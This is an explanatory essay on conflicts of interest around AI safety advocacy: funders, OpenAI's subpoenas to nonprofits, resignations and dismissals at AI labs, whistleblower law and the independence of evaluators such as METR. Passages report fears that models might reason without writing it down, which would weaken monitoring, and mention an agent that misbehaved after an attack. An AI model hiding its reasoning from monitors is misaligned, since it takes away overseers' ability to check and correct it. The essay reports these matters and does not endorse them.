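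The usual remedies for conflicts of interest are disclosure, divestment and recusal. With disclosure, readers learn about the interest, but it remains in place and they have to guess how much to discount the person's claims. Divestment means giving up the interest, which removes the prospect of gain but not old friendships or convictions. With recusal, the person keeps the interest but takes no part in the decision.

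Disclosure can even backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, volunteers guessed how much money was in a jar of coins, with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were higher. They inflated their advice further when they had to disclose this, and the volunteers did not discount it enough to make up the difference.

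### The donors

By the end of 2023, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had given more than $300 million to reduce risks from advanced AI, according to its public grants database. Only part of that money funded work that developers would consider criticism. One of the largest grants, $55 million in 2019, helped Georgetown University set up a research centre on security and technology, and many others funded technical research.

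The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly for Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, and recommended about $34 million in grants in 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, got most of its wealth from one gift in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it digital coins then worth about $665 million. Elon Musk had given the institute $10 million in 2015.

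Some of the groups that these donors might support are tiny. The Midas Project's founder told The Verge that the group took in less than $75,000 in the year before OpenAI's subpoena (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). He pointed to the group's Form 990, a tax return that anyone can read. The public versions of these returns usually leave out donors' names, so readers can see how much a nonprofit received but not who gave it, unless the nonprofit or the donor says so.

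These donors' most serious conflict of interest involves Anthropic. Tallinn led the company's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving, also invested. Moskovitz has reportedly since moved his stake into a nonprofit, so he would no longer gain personally, but his philanthropy may still have more to spend if Anthropic does well. Anthropic's co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, so some future watchdogs may be funded by money that came from a developer.

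If these interests were distorting criticism, advocates with money from Tallinn or Moskovitz would tend to be harder on OpenAI than on Anthropic for similar conduct. There is at least one clear counterexample. Wiblin hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which has depended on Open Philanthropy for much of its budget, and he attacked Anthropic for circulating a weak federal bill. A fair test would compare how the same groups treated both companies over many similar incidents, and would allow for real differences in the companies' behavior.

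### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of AI specialists on temporary fellowships in congressional offices and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy had helped to launch Horizon with nearly $3 million. Critics feared that the fellows would focus legislators on the risk of extinction and on licensing rules that might suit the leading developers. Open Philanthropy had ties to two of those developers. It had funded OpenAI, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran its AI policy grants, sat on Anthropic's board. Horizon said it did not use its fellows to push a policy agenda.

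The fellows had a conflict of interest by Thompson's definition, because they owed a duty to the legislator and the public while their pay, and perhaps their next job, depended on people with strong views about AI. But they had limited discretion, since legislators decide how to vote and many other lobbyists also reach them. Open Philanthropy had also listed its support in its public database. The article was good evidence that one set of donors had unusual access, but it did not show that a fellow had changed a bill to please them.

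That December, Politico also reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Those companies had a more direct interest in AI law than Moskovitz did, so any objection on principle to Horizon's fellows applied to these fellows too.

Recusal would work poorly in either case, because an AI fellow who could not work on AI would be no use to the office. Congress could instead pay for its own experts, as it did through its Office of Technology Assessment until it closed the office in 1995.

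### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required the largest AI developers to hire outside auditors every year. Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan AI, which sells tools for testing and securing AI models and launched publicly in July 2024, while legislators were still debating the bill. Opponents accused him of promoting a law that would create customers for his business.

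Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan was a conflict of interest. The company could have benefited without being an auditing firm, because developers facing an audit would have had more reason to buy safety tools. Hendrycks responded within weeks by giving up his shares, and he challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same.

Divestment removed his chance to profit from the shares, but he had supported the bill while he owned them, so a cautious reader still had a reason to look closely at the audit clause. The text was public, so anyone could judge whether the clause was unreasonable. Giving up a stake in a new company is also costly, so doing so is some evidence that he was sincere. He also remained a safety adviser to Musk's xAI for a nominal salary, although the bill would have put obligations on xAI too.

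### Why OpenAI went looking for Musk

The subpoenas came out of OpenAI's feud with Musk. He co-founded the organisation and put $38 million into it in its early years, according to KTVU's *Live updates* on the trial. He later accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge. In February 2025 he offered to buy OpenAI for $97.4 billion. Its board unanimously refused, and the company called the offer a "sham bid" meant to hinder its fundraising, Fortune (2025) reported. In April OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims asking the court to stop Musk's "unlawful and unfair action" and make him pay for the damage.

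Each side in an American lawsuit can demand evidence from the other, a process called discovery, and can use subpoenas to demand it from outsiders. OpenAI subpoenaed Meta on 18 June. Quartz reports that the court ruled on 9 July that evidence about Musk's bid was relevant to the first phase of the case. OpenAI told the court in August that Musk had approached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about financing a bid, though neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter of intent. So OpenAI had good reason to think that Musk was looking for allies, but this did not show that he had found any among small nonprofits.

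### What OpenAI demanded

According to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025), OpenAI served two subpoenas in early August on Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, one addressed to the group and one to him personally. On 19 August a man brought two more to the Oklahoma home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, who was away in California. Field names five other nonprofits that received subpoenas: the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō, the Future of Life Institute, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI). Most of the recipients had criticised OpenAI's plan to restructure its business.

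OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later published the requests to Encode, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces all nine. Six concern Musk, Meta or bids for OpenAI. They cover any role Musk had in founding or funding Encode, any coordination with him or Zuckerberg, and anything Encode knew about attempts to buy OpenAI. The request about Musk's role in founding Encode looks odd because Sneha Revanur founded the group in 2020, when she was 15.

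The other three requests went much further, because they did not require any connection to Musk:

- Records showing everyone who had ever funded Encode, with amounts and dates.
- All documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure, and any change to it.
- All documents and communications about SB 53, the California safety bill that Encode was supporting, or its effect on OpenAI.

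In its subpoena to The Midas Project, OpenAI also asked about all the group's funders and all its documents on OpenAI's structure. The subpoena to LASST reportedly covered SB 1047 and another California bill that might have blocked the restructuring.

Calvin waited until SB 53 was law to tell his story publicly, on 10 October. He wrote that OpenAI had demanded his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. The published text of the demand does not mention those people, but its request for every communication about SB 53 would include messages with them. Johnston wrote that OpenAI had asked for what was, "practically speaking", a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had talked to. In a later interview quoted by Futurism, he dropped the qualification and said OpenAI had asked for every former employee his group had spoken to. That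 exaggerates the wording of the request, though complying with it would have had much the same effect.

### OpenAI's reasons and the groups' replies

OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary told the San Francisco Standard that the groups kept avoiding the question of who funded them. She wanted to know whether their backers held direct stakes in competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Kwon said OpenAI chose Encode because it had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, had not fully disclosed its funding, and was a safety group taking Musk's side, which surprised him. He called the subpoenas routine and denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53.

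Kwon also thought people were reading too much into the word "all". He wrote that lawyers usually begin with broad requests and then negotiate over what the other side will produce. He added that Calvin should not have been surprised by the deputy who came to his door at dinner time, because the firm that served the papers said it had called ahead.

The groups denied that Musk was behind them. Calvin wrote that Encode had never spoken to him or taken his money. Johnston joked that if Musk was paying for The Midas Project, he was being "very thrifty about it". According to Field, the San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI at a meeting months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. Sharon Goldman (2025) noted in Fortune's *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* that the San Francisco Standard had found little evidence for OpenAI's suspicions.

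Some of that evidence was very weak. CANI's chair, Jeffrey Gardner, had lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The elderly couple who owned the house explained that their street used to be called Tesla Street. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits* recounts that OpenAI treated the company's name as a sign of Musk's involvement and called Gardner a "prop" used to hide an opponent's identity.

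The Future of Life Institute received a documented gift from Musk in 2015, and The Stanford Review lists the institute among Encode's funders. But Buterin's gift to the institute was more than 60 times as large, so a recent grant from it could hardly be called Musk's money. Tallinn's shares in Anthropic are a better answer to O'Leary's question. If the Review is right that his fund also supports Encode, Encode has a backer with a stake in an OpenAI competitor. OpenAI named the wrong competitor in its requests, and it could have learned about Tallinn's investment from the news.

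### What the demands cost

A subpoena burdens a small nonprofit even if the nonprofit never hands over a document. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance after his subpoena, but every insurer he approached turned him down. At least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

The Midas Project also had sources to protect, because it had helped compile *The OpenAI Files*, a report on the company's history that drew on confidential conversations with former employees. Handing over everything it had on OpenAI's governance would have revealed to the company who those people were. Once the subpoenas became public, OpenAI employees considering speaking to a watchdog had reason to worry. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the subpoenas also unsettled the leaders of other nonprofits,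 who were already uneasy about the OpenAI Foundation's close ties to the company.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, objected publicly, acknowledging a possible risk to his whole career. He wrote, "this doesn't seem great." He agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI, but he thought the company should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He compared the episode to the company's crisis in 2024 over agreements that stopped departing staff from criticising it. Helen Toner, a former board member who had voted to dismiss Altman, praised some of OpenAI's safety work but condemned its "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in policy. Her history with Altman might make a reader more cautious about her criticism than about Achiam's, which went against his personal interests.

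### What the courts settled

No court has ruled that the nonprofits had to hand over what OpenAI wanted, or that OpenAI acted improperly in asking for it. Encode sent a formal objection, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied. Kwon wrote in October that discovery had closed and that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered.

A magistrate judge who had earlier allowed OpenAI to investigate Musk's takeover plans began to reconsider in August 2025, "having seen the scope of the discovery" the company was pursuing. On 29 August, the judge blocked further discovery about the bid and any involvement by Meta for the time being, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025). Calvin described this as a judge chastising OpenAI for its behaviour in general, which is fair, but the ruling concerned Musk's bid and not the subpoenas to nonprofits.

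Musk wanted to keep evidence about xAI's business from the jury when the case went to trial in the spring of 2026. Shortly before the trial, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) allowed much of that evidence because Musk's credibility and possible financial incentives were "directly at issue". But the judge would not let the hearing become a "mini-trial about xAI". The ruling is a useful comparison because it allowed questions about a financial interest but limited how far they could go.

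In the same order, the judge ruled on OpenAI's attempt to exclude Stuart Russell, an AI safety expert at the University of California, Berkeley. The judge counted his AI safety policy work and his role in founding an association for safe AI as evidence of his expertise. The judge allowed him to testify about AI's risks in general and the incentives driving companies, but excluded his opinion that AI could become catastrophic to the extent that it relied on other people's estimates of the chance of extinction, which he had not analysed himself.

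In May 2026 the jury sided with OpenAI. The nonprofits were not parties to the case, so the verdict did not judge their complaints about the restructuring. The restructuring had gone ahead in October 2025, and neither California's nor Delaware's attorney general had objected to it.

### Whether OpenAI was right to ask

It was reasonable to ask whether Musk was paying OpenAI's critics. He runs a competing developer and had tried to buy OpenAI, so a secret grant from him would have been a serious conflict of interest. The conflict would have mattered most for the accounts that anonymous former employees had given The Midas Project, because outsiders could not check them.

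Experts disagreed about whether the question belonged in the lawsuit. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see how funding from Musk would be relevant. Michael Page, a former litigator, thought OpenAI's counterclaims gave it a right to evidence about Musk's alleged harassment, provided its requests were narrow and had some basis. Page had worked at OpenAI and later joined the Not For Private Gain campaign, so he was conceding a point to the other side.

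Companies generally have no legal right to know who funds their critics. In 2021 the US Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state, because it could deter people from supporting unpopular causes. Still, groups that demand openness from OpenAI would be more convincing if they voluntarily named their own large donors. Page says Encode did include funding information in its court brief, which weakens Kwon's main complaint, though Kwon could reply that the information was incomplete.

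The way OpenAI asked is much harder to defend. It could have started with tax returns, court filings and questions to Musk, who was already a party to the case and had to answer them. A short request for information about any money from Musk, Meta or their associates would have covered its stated worry. Encode's messages about SB 53 had little to do with that worry, and OpenAI demanded them while California's legislature was still considering the bill and OpenAI was trying to change it.

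Kwon's point about negotiation has some force in a dispute between large companies, which can afford to argue over every sentence. Yet even Meta told the court that OpenAI's request was "overly burdensome", according to Fortune (2026). An organisation with one employee has to find a lawyer before it can begin negotiating. Page also pointed out that The Midas Project, LASST and Ekō had filed no brief in Musk's case, so Kwon's reason for choosing Encode didn't apply to them. In Johnston's case, Kwon answered that The Midas Project had backed Musk's opposition to the restructuring, but by that reasoning, agreeing with Musk was enough to justify a subpoena.

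It is unclear whether OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. The journalist Timothy Lee suggested that the company might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. That plausibly explains the original subpoenas, but not why Kwon defended the requests after reading them. Whatever OpenAI intended, a critic deciding whether to challenge it in the future would face the same legal bill.

### The opponents' own interests

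The people who accuse safety advocates of hidden motives have interests of their own, many of them much larger than the advocates'. In November 2025, the New York Times counted at least 449 companies with ties to AI among the investments of David Sacks, a venture capitalist. He had already sold some holdings, and the White House had given him ethics waivers that let him work on technology policy while he kept others. Sacks denied wrongdoing, and his representatives said he had followed the rules.

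A waiver lets someone act despite a conflict of interest, so the person keeps the interest and can still take part in the decision. Sacks also had more power than any advocate. Mint reports that in May 2026 he persuaded President Trump, in a last-minute call, to drop an executive order that would have put AI models through an extended government review. Officials had worked on the order for months, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was among those caught off guard. The 2025 count of his investments does not show what he still owned in May 2026, and he had opposed such rules for years. But the decision affected the whole industry and nobody reviewed his advice, two conditions that Thompson thought made a conflict worse.

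Leading the Future, the political fund that opposes candidates who favour AI regulation, gets most of its money from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman and his wife. All of them could lose money if regulation held back the AI companies they own shares in. The fund is a super PAC, a committee that can raise unlimited amounts but must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission, so it is more open about its donors than many nonprofits. Its nonprofit affiliate, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors publicly. The fund has claimed that a "vast force" is trying to slow AI down, but its own declared income is about a thousand times The Midas Project's 2024 budget.

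Anthropic has funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic announced the gift, though the group is a kind of nonprofit that need not disclose its donors. Anthropic may well believe in the candidates' policies, but it also sells AI, competes with the company Brockman runs, and would have to follow any law the candidates passed. Candidates who accept Public First Action's help or benefit from Leading the Future's advertising will have a conflict of interest if they later write rules for AI developers.

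## Employees who resign or are dismissed

People who quit an AI developer to criticise it usually lose money, which makes it harder to claim that they were paid to do it. They have also worked inside the company, although employees see less than outsiders tend to assume. A researcher who trains models knows how fast the training is going and what colleagues say about it, but may know no more than a newspaper reader about what the board's safety committee has decided.

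### What giving up money shows

Economists call an action of this kind a costly signal. Michael Spence used the idea in 1973 to explain why employers value degrees. An employer can't see how able an applicant is, but if studying is harder for less able people, fewer of them will finish a degree. The degree is then evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing useful. A resignation can work in the same way:

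1. An employee who says that AI is frightening may or may not mean it, and saying so is cheap.
2. Resigning and giving up shares is expensive.
3. Someone who really thinks the company is endangering people gets something for that price, because they stop contributing to the danger and others may listen to them. Someone who is pretending gets much less.
4. Pretenders will therefore pay the price less often, so a person who has paid it is more likely to be sincere than one who has only talked.

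To use invented numbers, suppose 200 employees say that AI terrifies them, and half of them mean it. If 20% of the sincere employees and 2% of the others would resign over it and give up a million dollars in shares, then 22 people resign, of whom 20 are sincere. An employee who resigns is therefore about 91% likely to be sincere, compared with 50% for the whole group.

A resignation is much better evidence that the person believes there is a danger than that the person is right. If everyone at a company reads the same forums and eats with the same colleagues, and 60% of them would come to expect a catastrophe whether or not one was coming, a resignation there should not change an outsider's estimate of the danger. If the staff do notice some real signs, so that 60% would expect a catastrophe if one was coming but only 40% if none was, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and an outsider who began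 at 5% would move to about 7%.

A person's sincerity matters more when they report something they saw. If an engineer says that a safety test never ran, she may be lying or mistaken, and her sacrifice makes it less likely that she is lying.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and the "Right to Warn"

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI's governance staff in 2022 and left in April 2024. OpenAI asked him to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He refused, although he expected to lose his shares, which he valued at about $1.7 million, or some 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later dropped such threats and he kept the shares, but the loss he expected when he refused still bears on his sincerity.

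Much of what he said afterwards was prediction. He told the New York Times in June 2024 that he saw a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. Fortune (2024) reported that he also believed OpenAI was "fairly close" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and that the company was not ready for it. His job may have informed these views, but he could not know whether his predictions were right.

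Kokotajlo also reported things he had seen or heard at work, most specifically that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without waiting for approval from its joint safety board with OpenAI. Microsoft denied using the model, then withdrew its denial after the New York Times published the claim. This is modest evidence that a former employee's account can be more reliable than the company's. Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on AGI's risks, and said the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was considered appropriate to publish. Outsiders can't easily check either claim. When Fortune asked why so many of his colleagues had left, he could only say that he suspected they agreed with him.

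Another Fortune (2024) report, from May, listed Kokotajlo and William Saunders among the safety researchers who had left OpenAI that year, along with Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who worked closely with him. Several of these people had worked together, so their exits are better evidence of the mood on a few teams than across the company.

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen had worked or still worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, whereas many of the risks that worried them broke no law. They asked developers to accept four principles:

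- The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, or punish such criticism by taking away money a person has earned.
- It will give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- It will let current and former staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

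The letter's fourth proposal is the most demanding, because it lets the employee decide when the other channels have failed. OpenAI replied that it already had ways for staff to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. A reader can judge the letter's proposals without trusting the signatories' forecasts, since a hotline and freedom to criticise would be useful even at a company with ordinary risks.

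### Jacob Coxon

Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. When he resigned on 8 September 2026, he wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that his post drew more than 125 million views.

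Anthropic's staff must stay for six months before they own any of their shares. He left after four, giving up his shares two months before the company sold stock to the public. Anyone who leaves a job early forfeits something like this, but a person who cared mainly about money would probably have waited eight more weeks. He pointed out that without shares he had nothing to gain from a rise in Anthropic's price, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks his warning was advertising for the company.

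Four months is a short time to judge how a company governs itself, and Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried about the pressure to cut corners later, as the race became tighter. His statement that "Neither company is acting responsibly" is therefore a judgment of the race itself, and people who think someone responsible has to take part in it can accept all his facts and still disagree.

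Coxon's first-hand evidence was mostly about what his colleagues believe. He said they called the next year or two "crunch time", and that senior people sounded calmer in the press than in private. Two colleagues soon backed him up. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about what staff believe and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at over 10%, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Samuel Marks, who works on how people can supervise advanced AI, wrote in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause extinction, according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026).

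Coxon reported his colleagues' beliefs fairly, except that he said people feared extinction "by the end of the decade", about four years away, while Hubinger's figure covers ten years. The two replies add almost no support for the forecast, because the three men worked at the same company and had probably heard the same arguments.

Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe and is not clearly on track to have one. This admission is more useful than his 10% figure because it concerns his own work, which he knows firsthand. He also made it while he still had a job to lose. He added, as Coxon did on CNN, that current models do not threaten extinction.

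Anthropic had already said it was taking steps to put safety before speed when the two conflict. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. CNBC (2026) links the essay to the departure of researchers with such fears, although Amodei had worried about a race for years.

### Departures from Google DeepMind

Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google soon afterwards. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that he had enjoyed the work and loved his colleagues, but that his team at Google DeepMind was developing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already moving too fast. The only thing he disclosed about the company was what his team was building, which is unsurprising because Google makes AI chips. He did not accuse anyone of breaking a promise. His resignation shows that he meant what he said about the pace, but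 it is little evidence of how well Google governs itself.

Josh Engels, who left Google DeepMind for METR, has warned about AI that improves itself. His warning is a technical judgement that other specialists can test. Because he moved to an organisation that shares his worries, his departure is weaker evidence of sincerity than resigning without another job to go to would be.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

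On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and on making its models follow human intentions. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports that the company also alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not say what the information was. OpenAI later told NPR that the three had broken its rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

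The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The dispute grew out of the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. Investigators can read it to find out why an agent misbehaved, as OpenAI's staff did after the Hugging Face attack. In the summer of 2026, some researchers feared that companies would adopt new designs in which models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one. Balesni says he discussed the OpenAI proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and had permission to share with Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

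On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a technique of this sort. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", but the company began to look for a leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had exchanged messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and had set the messages to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

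Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, says the company told him, only verbally and without details, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (Indian Express, 2026) reproduces his post, which adds that he believes the real reason was his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor what models think. His account of what OpenAI told him is first-hand, while his view of its real motive is an inference that he was in a better position than most to make.

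Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had needed access to the inbox for earlier work and had asked the company almost a year before to remove that access. She says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with her having access. OpenAI may have objected to how she used it, but has not said so publicly.

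All three researchers deny passing secrets to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* describes the letter, in which they wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives. OpenAI replied on 9 October that it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter covered, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

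Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. The company had let its staff criticise it quite freely. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that in September Balesni put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%, and that Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so. Jakub Pachocki signed the July letter on pacing and is still chief scientist. The worry about leaks was also reasonable in itself. When Anthropic agreed to give METR access similar to an employee's, it withheld its models' designs because they might leak.

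But talking to METR was Korbak's job, and if Balesni had permission to talk to Greenblatt, the contact alone was not wrong. Deleting messages could hide a leak, although Korbak calls it basic security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI says that using Signal, which it had not approved, was not the only reason for the dismissals. The company also looks bad for dismissing three of its most active safety advocates on one day without giving them a written reason. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz thinks that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but he accepts that a company may have good legal and ethical reasons for keeping the details of a dismissal private. He also points out that OpenAI's statement that it agreed with the letter's recommendations is weak evidence, because the company would have said so either way.

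The three did not choose to lose their jobs, so losing them is only weak evidence that they are sincere. People who have just lost a job may also have a grievance. Their posts from September carry more weight because they show that the three held the same views while OpenAI still employed them.

Balesni and Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but on 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. All three researchers called the terms a retreat from the access that Altman had promised, Mowshowitz reports. The letter had also asked for clear rules on how staff may talk to outside safety groups, and there are now some strict ones. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts an assessor from Apollo Research, the assessor must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's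 *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says that assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. It has still not said publicly what information the three researchers mishandled.

### The case against believing them

The simplest complaint is that such people want attention. Fame can make up for what someone loses by resigning, which makes resignation weaker evidence of sincerity. If the prospect of television interviews led 10% of the pretenders in the earlier example to resign, instead of 2%, then 30 people would resign and only 20 of them would be sincere. Coxon had arranged an interview with the Wall Street Journal in advance, so he clearly hoped for an audience, although he says he first meant only to leave. But few people who quit an AI company become famous, and Coxon made his story less exciting by volunteering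 that he had seen no corners cut, which someone who only wanted attention would be unlikely to do.

Opponents also suspect that advocates arrange these departures, and some advocates do openly encourage them. Wiblin wants more staff to object inside their companies, and sometimes to quit and speak up in public. Such advice may affect when people leave and the words they use. The Stanford Review's evidence about the publicity for Coxon's resignation suggests that he had some help. But an employee about to take on a rich company would be wise to talk to a lawyer and a journalist first, and Hubinger later confirmed Coxon's main factual claim.

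Breaking a confidence is more serious. An employee who reveals secrets they promised to keep has broken their word, and a company may reasonably ask why anyone should believe them now. Publishing a model's design could also help competitors build stronger models sooner, which most safety advocates strongly want to avoid. But a breach of confidence gives little reason to doubt a document that proves genuine. Many critics never break a confidence. Coxon's public claims were mostly about attitudes, and the Right to Warn letter would protect trade secrets except as a last resort.

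Contented employees rarely talk to newspapers, so a reader who knows a company only through those who left will think its staff unhappier than they are. Wang wrote in September that 1,386 people had signed the letter on pacing, and guessed that they were 8% to 10% of the staff at the leading developers, which would mean that at least 90% had not signed.

Employees who don't criticize their company publicly are not necessarily contented. Some own shares and want the price to rise, some fear for their jobs, and others may dislike open letters. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published interviews about extinction with current and former AI company staff, and Mowshowitz notes that such interviews tend to come from people who have already left. An anonymous survey of everyone at a company would be far better evidence of what its employees believe than any number of resignations. Having an unrepresentative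 group of critics matters much less when one of them reports a specific event. If an employee shows that a safety board was bypassed, that finding stands even if most other employees were happy.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law written for these cases. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more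 than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

An employee who sues must show that a protected report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. An older California law protects employees in any industry who report a suspected breach of the law to the government or to a superior.

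Neither law covers a post on X or a message to METR, which is not a public authority. If Balesni or Korbak sued OpenAI under SB 53, they would do better to rely on the warnings they gave inside the company, and they would have to show that those warnings described a danger the act covers. Coxon spoke publicly and reported no breach of the law, so the act would have given him little protection if he had stayed.

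Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to protect such employees nationwide. In autumn 2026, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner was still asking for such protection in a statement for a Senate hearing at which Kokotajlo testified.

European law gives more protection to employees who go public. Since August 2026 the European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects people who speak publicly if official channels have failed to act or the danger to the public is imminent. In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, workers can report that someone's health or safety is "likely to be endangered" even if nobody has broken a law, and in serious cases they can tell the press. An employee who saw a dangerous test go ahead without safeguards could probably use that rule, but one who thinks there is a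 10% chance of human extinction might struggle to show that the danger is "likely".

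## Whether outside evaluators are independent

Employees risk their jobs when they report a problem, and readers can rarely check what they say. An outside evaluator can examine some of the same evidence without working for the developer, which makes its word more useful if it is independent. People tend to treat independence as something an evaluator either has or lacks, but it has at least four parts:

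- Money: the evaluator's income doesn't depend on what it concludes about the developer.
- People: its staff have no friendships, job prospects or convictions that would make them want a particular result.
- Access: the evaluator decides what it needs to see, and the developer can't steer it away from the worst evidence.
- Publication: the evaluator can publish what it finds, including things the developer would rather keep quiet.

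An evaluator can be independent in some ways but not others. In September 2026 Anthropic said it would bring in staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and CNBC reports that Anthropic will pay for their work. Accenture has many other clients and doesn't depend on the AI safety community for its staff, but on this job its customer is the company being examined. METR is in nearly the opposite position, because it refuses developers' money but has many friends among their employees. A newspaper can print almost anything it learns about a developer, but it has no right to inspect the company.

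METR is the best case for testing the four parts, because both OpenAI and Anthropic use it and its critics have studied it closely. It began inside the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, and separated from it in 2023. It still has fewer than 50 full-time employees.

### METR's money

On 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei proposed METR as a possible embedded evaluator, Bass (2026), who writes on Substack, claimed on X that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll". His post soon had nearly 5 million views. He called for a congressional investigation and described a chain of payments:

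1. Dustin Moskovitz put Anthropic shares now worth more than $7.7 billion into the Good Ventures Foundation, where they are most of the portfolio.
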